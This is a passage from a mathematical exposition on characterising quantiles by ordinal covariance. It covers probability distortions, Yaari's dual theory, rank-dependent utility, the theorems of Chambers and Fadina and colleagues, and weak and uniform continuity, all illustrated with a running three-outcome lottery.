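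*Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (Manski and Mullahy, 2025) applies the idea to public policy, with people in place of chance events. A utilitarian planner ranks policies by mean welfare, and a quantile planner ranks them by, for example, the welfare of the median person. The standard unit in health economics, the quality-adjusted life year, gives death the value 0 and perfect health the value 1. Ranking policies by the mean of these values requires a gain from 0.2 to 0.4 to be worth as much as a gain from 0.6 to 0.8, but ranking them by a quantile doesn't.

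The median still requires comparisons of welfare between people. It commutes with an increasing function that transforms everybody's welfare in the same way. If each person's welfare can be transformed by a different function, the order of people can change, and so can which person is at the median.

### Maps that commute with every utility transform

The evaluations so far produce a number. Chambers and colleagues instead study maps that turn one distribution into another. They show that the maps that commute with every utility transform, meaning every increasing continuous function applied to the payouts, are exactly the probability distortions.

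The distortion d(p) = p² replaces a ticket with the better of two independent copies, because both copies are at most x with probability F(x)². An increasing tax doesn't change which copy is better, so the economist in the previous section could distort before or after tax and get the same result. The order doesn't matter for other distortions either, because a distortion changes only the heights of the distribution function and a utility transform changes only the positions of its steps.

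The harder direction is that nothing else commutes. Let T be a map that commutes with every utility transform. The proof reads off the quantiles of T's output one at a time:

1. Fix a level p and assign to each lottery the p-quantile of the distribution that T makes from it.
2. T commutes with utility transforms, and so do quantiles. The resulting number therefore commutes with every increasing continuous function.
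3. By the theorem of Fadina and colleagues, to which the next section turns, only quantiles do this. So the number is a quantile of the original lottery, at some level g(p).
4. The level g(p) is the same for every lottery. Repeating this for all p shows that T only reassigns probability levels, so it is a distortion.

For the better of two tickets, g(p) = √p, so its median is the quantile of a single ticket at level √0.5, or about 0.707. In the running lottery, that quantile is 100. Manski uses the same fact in a job-search problem, where a person pays for n independent offers and keeps the best. The quantiles of the best offer follow directly from those of a single offer, but its expected value depends on n and on the distribution in a complicated way.

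Chambers and colleagues also prove the converse: a map that commutes with every probability distortion is a utility transform. The idea is that distortions can build any bounded lottery from a uniform one. For example, a payout uniform between −100 and 100 has a distribution function with height 0.5 at 0, 0.68 at 36 and 1 at 100. A distortion that jumps to 0.3 at height 0.5, to 0.7 at height 0.68 and to 1 at height 1 turns this payout into the running lottery. If T commutes with distortions, applying T to the running lottery gives the same result as applying T to the uniform payout and then distorting. What T does to the uniform payout therefore determines what it does to every other lottery on that interval. T must send each outcome x to some u(x) and keep the probabilities. Distortions that jump then rule out jumps in u.

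Distortions can fail to commute with transformations that aren't increasing, such as the absolute value. Take a ticket that pays −10 or 5 on a fair coin, and distort its cumulative probabilities with p². Distorting first gives −10 with probability 0.25 and 5 with probability 0.75, so taking absolute values then gives 10 with probability 0.25 and 5 with probability 0.75. Taking absolute values first gives 5 or 10 with equal probability, and distorting then gives 5 with probability 0.25 and 10 with probability 0.75.

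Chambers and colleagues mention one consequence for economic models in which people replace a complicated distribution with the best-fitting simple one, then guard against error by transforming utility exponentially. The order of these two steps matters because fitting isn't in general a distortion. For example, if we fit a normal distribution to incomes and then apply a curved utility function, the result is no longer normal, but if we apply the function first and then fit, the result is normal by construction. They acknowledge that it isn't fully clear how their results apply to economics beyond such cases.

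### Taking the mean afterwards

A distribution alone doesn't rank lotteries. In Menahem Yaari's dual theory of choice under risk, published in 1987, a person distorts a lottery's distribution and then takes the mean of the result. She can therefore dislike risk even if she values money linearly. The distortion d(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² replaces a lottery with the worse of two independent draws from it. After this distortion, the running lottery pays 0, 36 or 100 with probabilities 0.51, 0.40 and 0.09, so its score is 23.4, compared with an undistorted mean of 44.4.

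Yaari's dual theory replaces the independence axiom of expected utility, which says that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. The dual axiom mixes payouts instead of probabilities, by averaging the outcomes that two lotteries reach at the same probability level (Experimental Economics Center, 2006). For example, an equal mixture of the running lottery and a sure 20 pays 10, 28 or 60. This axiom makes sense only if averages of payouts are meaningful, and a relabelling generally doesn't preserve averages.

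Taking the mean at the end breaks covariance with increasing transformations. The expected payoff of the worse of two tickets is 0.40 × 36 + 0.09 × 100 = 23.4, and the square root of this is about 4.84. Taking square roots of the payoffs first gives an expected value of 0.40 × 6 + 0.09 × 10 = 3.3.

Covariance fails for almost every distortion. Let Y be the payout of a lottery X after distortion. Distortions commute with relabelling, so the score of f(X) is E[f(Y)], and covariance requires this to equal f(E[Y]). If Y can take more than one value, a strictly concave relabelling such as f(x) = x − e^(−x) makes E[f(Y)] smaller than f(E[Y]). So covariance holds only if the distortion reduces every lottery to a single certain payout.

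Applying this to a payout uniform between 0 and 100 shows that d must jump from 0 to 1 at one level p. Its value at the jump then decides the rule:

- If d(p) = 1, the score is the left quantile.
- If d(p) = 0, the score is the right quantile.
- If d(p) lies in between, a lottery whose distribution function is flat at height p keeps two outcomes, and covariance fails.

The textbook midpoint median belongs to the last case, with d(½) = ½. It leaves the probabilities of a fair coin that pays 0 or 100 unchanged, so it values the coin at its mean, 50. Yaari's representation theorem yields only continuous distortions, so no preference that satisfies his axioms has an ordinally covariant certainty equivalent.

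### Rank-dependent utility and set commutation

Rank-dependent utility, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, combines curved utility with probability distortion. A person applies u to the payouts, distorts the probabilities and takes the mean. With square-root utility and the worse-of-two distortion, the running lottery scores 3.3, so its certainty equivalent is 3.3² = 10.89. The certainty equivalent is 29.16 with curved utility alone and 23.4 with distortion alone. By the commutation theorem, the result is the same whether the person distorts before or after applying u.

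The relabelling identity holds here too. A person with utility u and distortion d who faces f(X) behaves like a person with utility u(f(x)) and the same distortion who faces X. Relabelling can therefore change the utility function but not the treatment of probabilities.

Chambers and colleagues describe the part of the requirement that still holds using a weaker property, set commutation, which concerns the distribution before the mean is taken. Under set commutation, the increasing function that relabels the output can differ from the one that relabels the input. With square-root utility, doubling the payouts of the running lottery turns the utilities 0, 6 and 10 into 0, 8.49 and 14.14, so the output grows by a factor of √2 instead of 2. In general, if w relabels the input, then u(w(u⁻¹(y))) relabels the output, and every output relabelling arises this way from some input relabelling. Chambers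 and colleagues prove that a map that respects first-order stochastic dominance satisfies set commutation with the utility transforms if and only if it combines a distortion with a strictly increasing continuous u whose range is the whole real line. They prove a parallel result for set commutation with right-continuous distortions.

Evaluations that end in a mean don't have the weaker property either. As the previous section showed, the running lottery and a sure 44.4 have equal means, but their means differ after taking square roots, so the new mean can't be a function of the old one. Chambers and colleagues prove that a law-invariant evaluation of bounded lotteries has the set-commutation property only if it is a quantile or a strictly monotone function of one, such as twice the median or minus the median.

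## Why the full requirement leaves only quantiles

The previous section relied on the claim that only quantiles are ordinally covariant. How far this holds depends on which functions an evaluation has to commute with. Ordinal covariance concerns relabellings, which are strictly increasing and continuous and take every real value. Fadina and colleagues require an evaluation to commute with every continuous function that never falls, even if it has flat stretches or a limited range. Examples include a cap that turns every payout above 36 into 36, and a constant function. Below, "increasing" means never falling, and "strictly increasing" rules out flat stretches as well.

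A law-invariant evaluation commutes with every increasing continuous function if and only if it is a left or right quantile at some fixed level. This theorem applies to any collection of payouts that includes all the bounded ones.

### Quantiles commute with increasing continuous functions

Hosseini (2010), in *Quantiles Equivariance*, proves this direction from a description of the left quantile. The left quantile of X at level p is the only number q such that F(q) is at least p and F(x) is below p for every x below q. Let f be increasing and continuous from the left. Then f(q) has the same two properties for the payout f(X):

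1. Whenever X is at most q, f(X) is at most f(q). So the probability that f(X) is at most f(q) is at least F(q), which is at least p.
2. Take any y below f(q). As x approaches q from below, f(x) approaches f(q), so some x below q has f(x) > y. If f(X) is at most y, then X is below x, and the probability of that is at most F(x), which is less than p.

So f(q) is the left quantile of f(X). A symmetric argument shows that right quantiles commute with right-continuous increasing functions, so both kinds commute with continuous increasing functions.

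Hosseini points out that textbooks on quantile regression often omit the continuity condition. Without it, the left quantile of f(X) can differ from f(q), as the jump example in the previous section showed. The difference can be arbitrarily large in the units of the outcome, but it is harmless in terms of probability, because f(q) always lies between the left and right quantiles of f(X) at level p, and f(X) has zero probability of falling strictly between them.

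He also illustrates the trouble with the midpoint median with a practical example. Two students summarise ten earthquakes, one using shaking amplitude and the other using Richter magnitude, which is the base-10 logarithm of amplitude. Averaging the two middle amplitudes gives about 179,352, while averaging the two middle magnitudes and converting back gives about 178,692. With the left median, both students would have picked the same earthquake.

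### No value inside a gap

For the converse, let ρ be any law-invariant evaluation that commutes with every increasing continuous function. The running lottery X pays 0, 36 or 100, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Let f send each x between 0 and 36 to x²/36 and leave all other numbers unchanged. This function is continuous and strictly increasing, and it lowers every number strictly between 0 and 36. For example, it sends 18 to 9. The lottery never pays an amount in that range, so f(X) = X, and covariance gives ρ(X) = f(ρ(X)). Therefore ρ(X) cannot lie strictly between 0 and 36.

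A similar function excludes every value strictly between 36 and 100. Doubling all negative numbers excludes values below 0, and doubling the excess over 100 excludes values above 100, so only 0, 36 and 100 remain.

Suppose a payout never falls strictly between a and b. The function that sends x to a + (x − a)²/(b − a) in this gap, and leaves the rest of the line alone, is increasing and doesn't change the payout. By covariance, it can't change the value assigned to the payout. Since the function moves every point in the gap, that value must lie outside the gap. For a sure payment of c, the same reasoning on both sides of c leaves c as the only possible value, so constancy follows from covariance.

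All these functions are relabellings, so the conclusion holds for every ordinally covariant evaluation. Chambers's proof also begins by showing that a lottery with two possible outcomes must have one of them as its value, according to *An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (Bellini and Peri, 2022).

Much of the requirement's restriction already comes from this step. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility values the running lottery at 29.16, which lies strictly between its payoffs of 0 and 36. Covariance rules out any such intermediate value, because an increasing transformation can move it while leaving 0 and 36 fixed.

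### A uniform payout fixes the level

Let U be uniform between 0 and 1, and let p = ρ(U). By the argument about gaps, p is at least 0 and at most 1.

Other payouts are increasing continuous functions of U, so covariance determines their values from p, the value of U. If p = 0.3, then 100U has value 30 and U² has value 0.09. Both values are 0.3-quantiles. For example, U² is at most 0.09 exactly when U is at most 0.3, which happens with probability 0.3.

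The same reasoning covers every bounded payout without gaps. For any payout X, let q(u) be its left quantile at level u. Since U is uniform, q(U) has the same distribution as X. If X has no gaps, q is continuous, and we can extend it beyond 0 and 1 by constants. Then ρ(X) = ρ(q(U)) = q(p), the p-quantile of X.

Such a payout may have atoms, which are single outcomes with positive probability. For instance, capping U at 0.6 gives the outcome 0.6 a probability of 0.4. The capped payout is still an increasing continuous function of U, and its value is the smaller of p and 0.6.

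### Gaps and atoms

The running lottery needs a different argument because its quantile function jumps from 0 to 36 and from 36 to 100. Fadina and colleagues first handle payouts that have gaps but no atoms. Suppose Y is uniform between 0 and 30 with probability 0.3, and uniform between 50 and 120 with probability 0.7. Its distribution function G rises steadily from 0 to 0.3 between 0 and 30, stays flat between 30 and 50, and then rises steadily to 1 at 120.

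G is itself an increasing continuous function, and G(Y) is uniform between 0 and 1. So G(ρ(Y)) = ρ(G(Y)) = p, which means ρ(Y) is a point where G equals p. If p = 0.2, that point is 20. If p = 0.5, it is 70. If p = 0.3, G equals p everywhere from 30 to 50, but ρ(Y) can't be inside the gap, so it is either 30, the left quantile, or 50, the right quantile.

The evaluation must use the same end of the gap for every payout without atoms that has a gap at height p. To see this for p = 0.3, suppose that Y has value 30, the left end of its gap, and that another payout Z without atoms has a gap at the same height but has the right end as its value. Let f send everything up to 30 to 0 and everything from 50 upwards to 1, and rise linearly in between. Then f(Y) pays 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, and its value is f(30) = 0. A function that flattens Z around its own gap in the same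 way produces a payout with the same distribution but value 1, which contradicts law invariance.

Flattening also settles the running lottery. Suppose p = 0.5.

1. Send 0 to 0 and everything from 36 upwards to 1, with a straight line in between. The lottery becomes a payout of 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7, which has the same distribution as f(Y).
2. Since Y has value 70, f(Y) has value f(70) = 1. So the flattened lottery has value 1, and the original lottery has value 36 or more.
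3. Next, send everything up to 36 to 0 and everything from 100 upwards to 1. The lottery becomes a payout of 0 with probability 0.7 and 1 with probability 0.3. Comparing it with a payout that has no atoms and a gap at height 0.7 shows that its value is 0, so the original lottery has value 36 or less.

The value is therefore 36, the median. The same steps for other values of p reproduce the table of quantiles in the first section. When p is exactly 0.3 or 0.7, the result depends on which end of a gap the evaluation uses.

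Other bounded payouts may mix atoms, gaps and continuous stretches. Suppose one of them had a value v below its p-quantile w. If there is a gap between v and w, flattening around that gap gives a contradiction, as it would for the lottery. If there is no gap, we can raise every outcome below v to v and lower every outcome above w to w. The result has no gaps, so its value is its p-quantile, which is w. But this transformation leaves v unchanged, so by covariance the value is also v, a contradiction. The case where v is above w is similar.

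For unbounded payouts, the increasing function ½ + arctan(x)/π maps the real line to the interval between 0 and 1. The transformed payout is bounded, so its value is a quantile at level p, and applying the inverse function gives the corresponding quantile of the original payout. The extreme levels 0 and 1 are excluded because an unbounded payout may have no largest or smallest outcome.

Two values therefore determine such an evaluation. Its value for a uniform payout fixes the level p, and its value for a lottery that gives the lower of two outcomes with probability p determines whether the evaluation is the left or right quantile.

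### What comes free

The proof doesn't assume that more money is better, but monotonicity follows because quantiles are monotone. Fadina and colleagues believe theirs is the first characterisation of quantiles that doesn't assume monotonicity. Part of it follows directly from the requirement. If f is increasing and continuous, and f(x) is at least x for every x, then ρ(f(X)) = f(ρ(X)) is at least ρ(X), so raising payouts with such a function never lowers the value. But stochastic dominance covers many other comparisons. For example, a coin flip that pays 36 or 100 dominates a sure 36, but no function turns the sure payment into the coin flip.

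The full requirement also implies locality, a property defined by Bellini and Peri. An evaluation is local if its value depends only on the shape of the distribution function near that value. To see why this follows, consider two payouts whose distribution functions agree between a and b, where the value of the first lies strictly between a and b. If we raise all outcomes below a to a and lower all outcomes above b to b, the two payouts have the same distribution and therefore the same value. Under the requirement, the original values change in the same way as the outcomes. The first value stays the same because it lies strictly between a and b. The second value cannot have moved to a or b, so it also stays the same, and the two original values are equal.

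The single axiom in *One axiom to rule them all*, by Fadina and colleagues, is very strong. In an earlier version, dated October 2021, they show that commuting with every increasing, left-continuous function is equivalent to five properties together: constancy, monotonicity, lower semicontinuity, locality, and commuting with the addition of a constant. Someone who doubts locality, for example because the size of a rare catastrophe ought to matter, has as much reason to doubt the single axiom.

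### Which functions to include

As the second section showed, the requirement can't extend to every increasing function. The original argument by Fadina and colleagues uses two functions, f and g, that take only the values 0 and 1. Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 100 and the evaluation assigns it the value r. Let f send outcomes of r or more to 1, and let g send only outcomes strictly above r to 1. Then f(X) and g(X) have the same distribution, but the requirement would give them different values, f(r) = 1 and g(r) = 0.

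The left median commutes with g, and the right median commutes with f. With r = 50, f(X) and g(X) each equal 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Their left median is 0, which equals g(50), and their right median is 1, which equals f(50). At the jump, g is continuous from the left and f from the right, so the example matches Hosseini's two conditions.

The proof takes only a few lines if we allow functions that jump but are continuous from the left, as Fadina and colleagues did in their proof published in 2021. The left quantile function q of any bounded payout is increasing and continuous from the left, even if the payout's possible values have gaps, so q is one of the functions we allow. The payout has the same distribution as q(U), so its value is q(p). For the running lottery with p = 0.3, this value is the left quantile, 0.

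| The evaluation must commute with | Law-invariant evaluations that do |
|---|---|
| every increasing function | none |
| every increasing function continuous from the left | left quantiles |
| every increasing function continuous from the right | right quantiles |
| every increasing continuous function | left and right quantiles |
| every relabelling | left and right quantiles, and others |

The last row is ordinal covariance. A relabelling never merges two outcomes, so it neither removes atoms from a payout nor creates them. An evaluation can therefore treat payouts with atoms differently from those without. Fadina and colleagues build a rule that uses one quantile level for payouts without atoms and another for the rest.

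One rule assigns the median to payouts without atoms and the left 0.25-quantile to payouts with them. It commutes with every relabelling, but it is neither a quantile nor monotone. A payout that is uniform between 0 and 100 has value 50. Rounding every outcome above 90 up to 100 lowers no outcome, but it creates an atom at 100, so the value falls to 25.

### Chambers's theorem

Chambers added two conditions to exclude such rules while keeping only relabellings. His theorem, first in a 2006 working paper and then in the 2009 article, characterises quantiles by ordinal covariance, monotonicity under first-order stochastic dominance, and upper semicontinuity. As Bellini and Peri state it, upper semicontinuity gives right quantiles and lower semicontinuity gives left ones.

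For bounded payouts, monotonicity alone is enough. Fadina and colleagues state this as a corollary in their 2021 version, and it also follows from the main theorem:

1. Suppose ρ is monotone and ordinally covariant, and the payouts X and Y never differ by more than ε. Then X never exceeds Y + ε, so ρ(X) is at most ρ(Y + ε) = ρ(Y) + ε. The same holds with X and Y exchanged, so the values differ by at most ε.
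2. Let f be any increasing continuous function, such as a cap. For every ε above 0, the function f(x) + εx is a relabelling, because the extra term removes flat stretches and makes the function cover the whole line. Therefore ρ(f(X) + εX) = f(ρ(X)) + ερ(X).
3. As ε shrinks to 0, the payout f(X) + εX gets uniformly close to f(X), because X is bounded. By step 1, the left side tends to ρ(f(X)). The right side tends to f(ρ(X)).
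4. So ρ commutes with every increasing continuous function, and by the main theorem it is a quantile.

The reasoning from scales of measurement in the second section justifies requiring an evaluation to commute only with relabellings. Switching between two scales with the same order never merges outcomes, as a cap does, so the reasoning doesn't extend to caps. Monotonicity supplies the missing justification, and few people would reject it when the outcomes are monetary gains. Ordinal covariance together with monotonicity is therefore easier to defend than the full requirement stated as a single axiom, even though the two lead to the same rules for bounded payouts.

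The 2021 corollary also covers unbounded payouts, and there it is wrong. Consider the rule that takes the left median of payouts with an upper bound and the left 0.75-quantile of payouts without one. A relabelling covers the whole line, so it never turns a payout of one kind into the other, and the rule commutes with every relabelling. The rule is also monotone:

- If both payouts are of the same kind, the rule compares them at the same quantile level.
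- If the dominating payout has no upper bound and the other does, the 0.75-quantile of the first is at least its median, which is at least the median of the second.
- A payout with an upper bound can't dominate one without, because the latter always has some chance of exceeding the bound.

So Chambers's continuity condition is needed for unbounded payouts. The rule in this example violates it in both directions. If payouts with no upper bound converge weakly to a bounded one, because their long tail becomes less and less likely, the value jumps down in the limit. If a long tail is cut off at higher and higher points, the value jumps up in the limit. Chambers's result for unbounded payouts uses relabellings that may also take infinite values. Fadina and colleagues prove in the same 2021 version that ordinary relabellings suffice if the rule is semicontinuous.

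Chambers and Miller (2023), in *Multiple Adjusted Quantiles*, need covariance only for changes of unit and origin, an even smaller set of functions, because they add other strong conditions. Bellini and Liebrich treat covariance as a matter of degree.

### Rankings that survive every increasing function

The theorem also applies to a person who ranks payouts without giving them numbers. Suppose the ranking depends only on distributions, compares every pair of payouts, is transitive, and gives every payout a certainty equivalent. Suppose also that whenever X is ranked at or below Y, f(X) is ranked at or below f(Y) for every increasing continuous f. Since f may merge outcomes, a strict preference may turn into a tie, but it may never reverse. Fadina and colleagues prove that such a person either maximises a quantile, minimises a quantile, or is indifferent between all payouts. The proof depends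 on how she ranks a sure 0 against a sure 1:

- Suppose she prefers 1. Then she prefers the larger of any two sure amounts. If she ranked some y at or below a smaller amount x, an increasing continuous function that sends x to 0 and y to 1 would force her to rank 1 at or below 0. So each payout X has exactly one certainty equivalent c(X). By the same steps as in the lemma of the second section, c commutes with every increasing continuous function. By the main theorem, c is a quantile, and she maximises it.
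- If she prefers 0, the same argument with the order reversed shows that she minimises a quantile.
- If she is indifferent between 0 and 1, she is indifferent between all sure amounts, because an increasing continuous function can carry 0 and 1 to any two of them. Every payout has a certainty equivalent, so she is indifferent between all payouts.

For bounded payouts, Fadina and colleagues show that certainty equivalents exist if and only if some numerical score represents the ranking. So someone who thinks of a risk evaluation as a number has already assumed that certainty equivalents exist.

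Allowing functions that merge outcomes matters here too. The previous section described a person who compares medians first and, if they tie, 0.8-quantiles. Every relabelling preserves her ranking, but merging outcomes can reverse it. She prefers a sure 40 to the running lottery, whose median is 36. Let f leave outcomes up to 36 unchanged, send those from 36 to 40 to 36, and subtract 4 from larger ones. The lottery then pays 0, 36 or 96, and the sure payment becomes 36. The medians tie, so she now prefers the lottery, because its 0.8-quantile is 96 and the sure payment's is 36.

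If the ranking must also be preserved under transformations that jump but are continuous from the left, only left quantiles remain, apart from complete indifference. A person who maximises the right median is indifferent between a coin that pays 0 or 100 and a payout uniformly distributed between 50 and 150, since both have a right median of 100. If a contract replaces each payout with 1 when it is strictly above 100 and with 0 otherwise, the coin always yields 0. The uniform payout yields 0 or 1 with equal probability and has a right median of 1, so the person now prefers it.

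### Decreasing functions and the median

Some changes of scale reverse the order of outcomes. For drivers on a 60-kilometre road, a higher speed means a shorter journey time. A median speed of 80 kilometres per hour corresponds to a median time of 45 minutes, but the 0.25-quantile of speed corresponds to the 0.75-quantile of time, because the slowest quarter of drivers take the longest. Hosseini gives the general rule that, for a continuous decreasing function f, the left quantile of f(X) at level p is f applied to the right quantile of X at level 1 − p.

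If an evaluation must also commute with decreasing continuous functions, its level p has to be ½. The function 1 − x turns the uniform payout U into 1 − U, which is also uniform between 0 and 1. The value of 1 − U is therefore p by law invariance and 1 − p by covariance, so p = ½.

Fadina and colleagues use this to prove that, for payouts without gaps, the median is the only evaluation that commutes with every monotone continuous function, increasing or decreasing. They know of no earlier characterisation of the median, but Chambers had already shown in *Quantiles and Medians*, a 2005 working paper, that adding covariance under negation to his other conditions leads to a generalised median.

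The restriction to payouts without gaps is necessary. A fair coin that pays −1 or 1 has the same distribution after we change its sign, so its value must equal its own negative, which makes it 0. But 0 lies in the gap between the payouts, so a continuous increasing function can move 0 while leaving −1 and 1 fixed, and the value would have to change even though the coin does not. Therefore no law-invariant evaluation of all bounded payouts commutes with both increasing and decreasing continuous functions. For example, the left median of the coin is −1, and after a change of sign it is still −1 instead of 1.

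### Intervals instead of numbers

A rule can also report an interval instead of a single number. An increasing continuous function maps an interval to the one between the images of its endpoints, so an interval-valued rule commutes with these functions exactly when both endpoints do. By the main theorem, each endpoint is then a quantile. One example is the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, a common summary of a forecast.

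If the rule must also commute with decreasing functions, the two endpoints must swap when the order reverses. Fadina and colleagues show that the endpoints must then be quantiles at levels p and 1 − p, one left and the other right. For the running lottery with p = 0.3, the interval from the left 0.3-quantile to the right 0.7-quantile runs from 0 to 100, and the interval from the right 0.3-quantile to the left 0.7-quantile is the single point 36.

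Exactly one interval rule commutes with both increasing and decreasing functions and contains no smaller rule that does. It reports the interval from the left median to the right median. For a payout without gaps this is a single number, the median, and for a coin that pays −1 or 1 it is the whole interval from −1 to 1. If the rule has to commute only with increasing functions, the smallest rules each report a single quantile, left or right, at any level.

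## Continuity under weak convergence

Suppose two analysts estimate the chance that a ticket pays 100 rather than 0, one at 49% and the other at 51%. Their estimates barely differ, but the first gives a median of 0 and the second a median of 100. Quantiles at other levels have similar jumps, and so does every other ordinally covariant evaluation.

A weakly continuous evaluation would not jump like this, because a small enough error in a distribution would cause only a small error in its value. The value computed from a growing sample would also converge to the true value, unlike the sample median of the fair coin in the first section.

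### Covariance forces a jump

Let B(t) be the lottery that pays 1 with probability t and 0 otherwise, and let ρ be any ordinally covariant evaluation.

1. B(t) never pays anything strictly between 0 and 1. By the argument about gaps in the previous section, ρ(B(t)) is either 0 or 1.
2. B(0) is a sure 0 and B(1) is a sure 1. Constancy follows from covariance, so their values are 0 and 1.
3. As t rises from 0 to 1, the value starts at 0, ends at 1 and is never anything else. It must therefore jump at some t.
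4. The lottery itself changes continuously. Between the outcomes 0 and 1 its distribution function has height 1 − t, so if t(n) tends to t, then B(t(n)) converges weakly to B(t).

So ρ is not weakly continuous. The proof doesn't assume that more money is better or rely on the theorem that reduces these evaluations to quantiles. If ρ is the quantile at level p, the jump is at t = 1 − p.

Much weaker forms of covariance lead to the same conflict. Let ρ be weakly continuous and satisfy constancy, and suppose it commutes with a single relabelling g that leaves two outcomes a and b fixed. A lottery that pays only a or b is unchanged by g, so g must also leave its value fixed. As the chance of b rises from 0 to 1, the value moves continuously from a to b, so g must leave every number in between fixed. A weakly continuous evaluation with constancy therefore can't commute with, for example, a tax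 that leaves incomes of 0 and 100 alone and lowers every income in between. The mean commutes with functions of the form cx + d, but these cause no conflict because the only one with two fixed points is the identity.

Replacing weak convergence with convergence in total variation does not restore continuity. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Fewer sequences of distributions converge under this stricter notion of closeness, which leaves fewer sequences along which an evaluation could jump. But the total variation distance between B(s) and B(t) is |s − t|, so B(s) still converges to B(t) as s approaches t, and the proof works unchanged. It also works for any other notion of closeness under which a small change in t makes a small change to B(t).

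### The continuity that quantiles keep

Near probability one half, the two medians of a coin that pays 0 or 100 are:

| Chance of 100 | Left median | Right median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.51 | 100 | 100 |

At exactly one half, the left median is the lower of the two nearby values and the right median is the higher. More generally, every left quantile is lower semicontinuous under weak convergence, and every right quantile is upper semicontinuous. To see why, let Fₙ converge weakly to F, and let q and r be the left and right quantiles of F at level p.

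- Take any x below q at which F is continuous. Then F(x) is below p, so Fₙ(x) is below p for all large n, and the left quantile of Fₙ is above x. We can choose x as close to q as we like, because F has at most countably many jumps. So the lower limit of the left quantiles is at least q.
- Take any x above r at which F is continuous. Then F(x) is above p, so Fₙ(x) is above p for all large n, and the right quantile of Fₙ is at most x. So the upper limit of the right quantiles is at most r.

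Bellini and Liebrich use the fact that a monotone evaluation is lower semicontinuous exactly when it is continuous along sequences that improve steadily towards their limit, and upper semicontinuous exactly when it is continuous along sequences that worsen steadily towards it. For example, the left median of the coin is continuous as the chance of 100 rises towards one half, but not as it falls towards one half.

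Bellini and Peri combine the two halves to show that, in the limit, the quantiles of Fₙ can't fall below q or rise above r. If q = r, these quantiles must converge to the common value, so both quantiles are weakly continuous at every distribution whose quantile is unique. Weak continuity can fail only where the distribution function is flat at height p. For the running lottery, which pays 0, 36 or 100 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, this happens only at p = 0.3 and p = 0.7.

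When the quantile is not unique, nearby distributions can have quantiles anywhere between q and r. A ticket that pays 0 with probability 0.49, 50 with probability 0.02 and 100 with probability 0.49 is very close to the fair coin that pays 0 or 100, and its median is 50. Replacing the 50 with any other number between 0 and 100 makes that number the median.

If two distribution functions never differ by more than ε, the left p-quantile of one lies between the left quantiles of the other at levels p − ε and p + ε. For the running lottery, the median therefore stays at 36 as long as the error in the cumulative probabilities is below 0.2, but an error of 0.01 is enough to move the left 0.31-quantile from 36 to 0.

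A unique quantile can still be sensitive to small changes in the distribution. Suppose a ticket pays 0 with probability 0.49, 100 with probability 0.49, and otherwise an amount uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Its only median is 50, so the median is weakly continuous there. But moving a probability of 0.01 from the outcome 100 to the outcome 0 lowers the median to 0. Weak continuity guarantees that small enough errors in the distribution have little effect on the median, but it doesn't determine how small they must be.

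### Which semicontinuity Chambers used

Summaries of Chambers's characterisation of quantiles seem to disagree about which kind of semicontinuity it assumes. The abstracts of his 2006 working paper and 2009 article list ordinal covariance, monotonicity and upper semicontinuity as the conditions, but Fadina and colleagues write that he used lower semicontinuity.

Both descriptions are correct because the theorem has two halves, given in the previous section, one for right quantiles and one for left. In the 2021 version of their paper, Fadina and colleagues quote the theorem with lower semicontinuity and left quantiles, then cite it with upper semicontinuity in a proof about right quantiles. Later papers tend to quote the half about lower semicontinuity because they define "the quantile" as the left quantile.

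Either half follows from the other by a change of sign. Given an evaluation ρ, define ρ*(X) = −ρ(−X). If f is a relabelling, then so is the function −f(−x), which makes ρ* ordinally covariant whenever ρ is. Monotonicity also carries over, because the two sign changes cancel. But the outer minus sign reverses the direction of semicontinuity, so ρ* is upper semicontinuous when ρ is lower semicontinuous. If ρ is the left quantile at level p, then ρ* is the right quantile at level 1 − p.

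Chambers and Miller pair the conditions in the same way, using lower semicontinuity for lower (left) quantiles and upper semicontinuity for upper (right) ones. They also describe distribution functions as upper semicontinuous. This separate property means that a distribution function takes the higher value at each jump, and it holds for every distribution, whichever quantile we use.

For bounded payouts, covariance and monotonicity already restrict the evaluation to quantiles, so semicontinuity only determines whether the quantile is left or right. The choice matters to a regulator who accepts every position worth at least some amount c. Under an upper semicontinuous evaluation, limits of acceptable positions are acceptable. Under a lower semicontinuous one, limits of positions worth at most c are also worth at most c, but a sequence of acceptable positions can have an unacceptable limit.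 With c = 100 and the left median, a coin that pays 100 with probability 0.5 + 1/n is acceptable for every n, but the limit, a fair coin, isn't.

### Errors in payouts and errors in probabilities

Quantiles are continuous in the uniform distance between quantile functions, a common measure of closeness. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' quantiles at any one level, so if it is at most ε, every quantile differs by at most ε. The impossibility proof fails under this distance. If s and t differ, then at some levels one of the lotteries B(s) and B(t) pays 0 and the other pays 1, so the distance between them is 1.

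Two distributions are close in this sense when we can turn one into the other by changing every payout a little. Rounding all payouts to the nearest euro, for example, moves the distribution by at most half a euro. Weak closeness also allows an arbitrary change to the payout on an event of small probability. Quantiles are therefore stable under small errors in payouts, but can be unstable under small errors in probabilities. Sampling produces errors in probabilities, so uniform continuity is little help in estimating a quantile from data. If 1,000 tosses of the fair coin yield 510 wins, the uniform distance between the sample and the true distribution is 100, the largest it could be.

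It does have a use in theory. Fadina and colleagues prove that an evaluation is a left or right quantile if and only if it has three properties:

- It commutes with adding a constant to all payouts.
- It commutes with multiplying gains by one non-negative number and losses by another.
- It is continuous under the uniform distance between quantile functions.

The first two properties together cover every tax with brackets. For example, we can apply the tax from the second section by subtracting 20, halving any positive result, and adding 20 back. Repeating this at other thresholds produces any number of brackets, and a schedule with enough brackets can approximate any increasing continuous function on a bounded range as closely as we like. Uniform continuity then extends covariance from the bracketed schedules to all such functions.

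Fadina and colleagues point out that the third property is standard. Every law-invariant monetary risk measure has it, where "monetary" means that the measure is monotone and that adding a sure amount to the outcome changes it one for one. The mean and Expected Shortfall both have the third property but lack the second. For example, a coin that pays −10 or 10 has mean 0. Halving only the gains changes the mean to −2.5, but applying the same function to 0 leaves it at 0.

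### Weakly continuous evaluations

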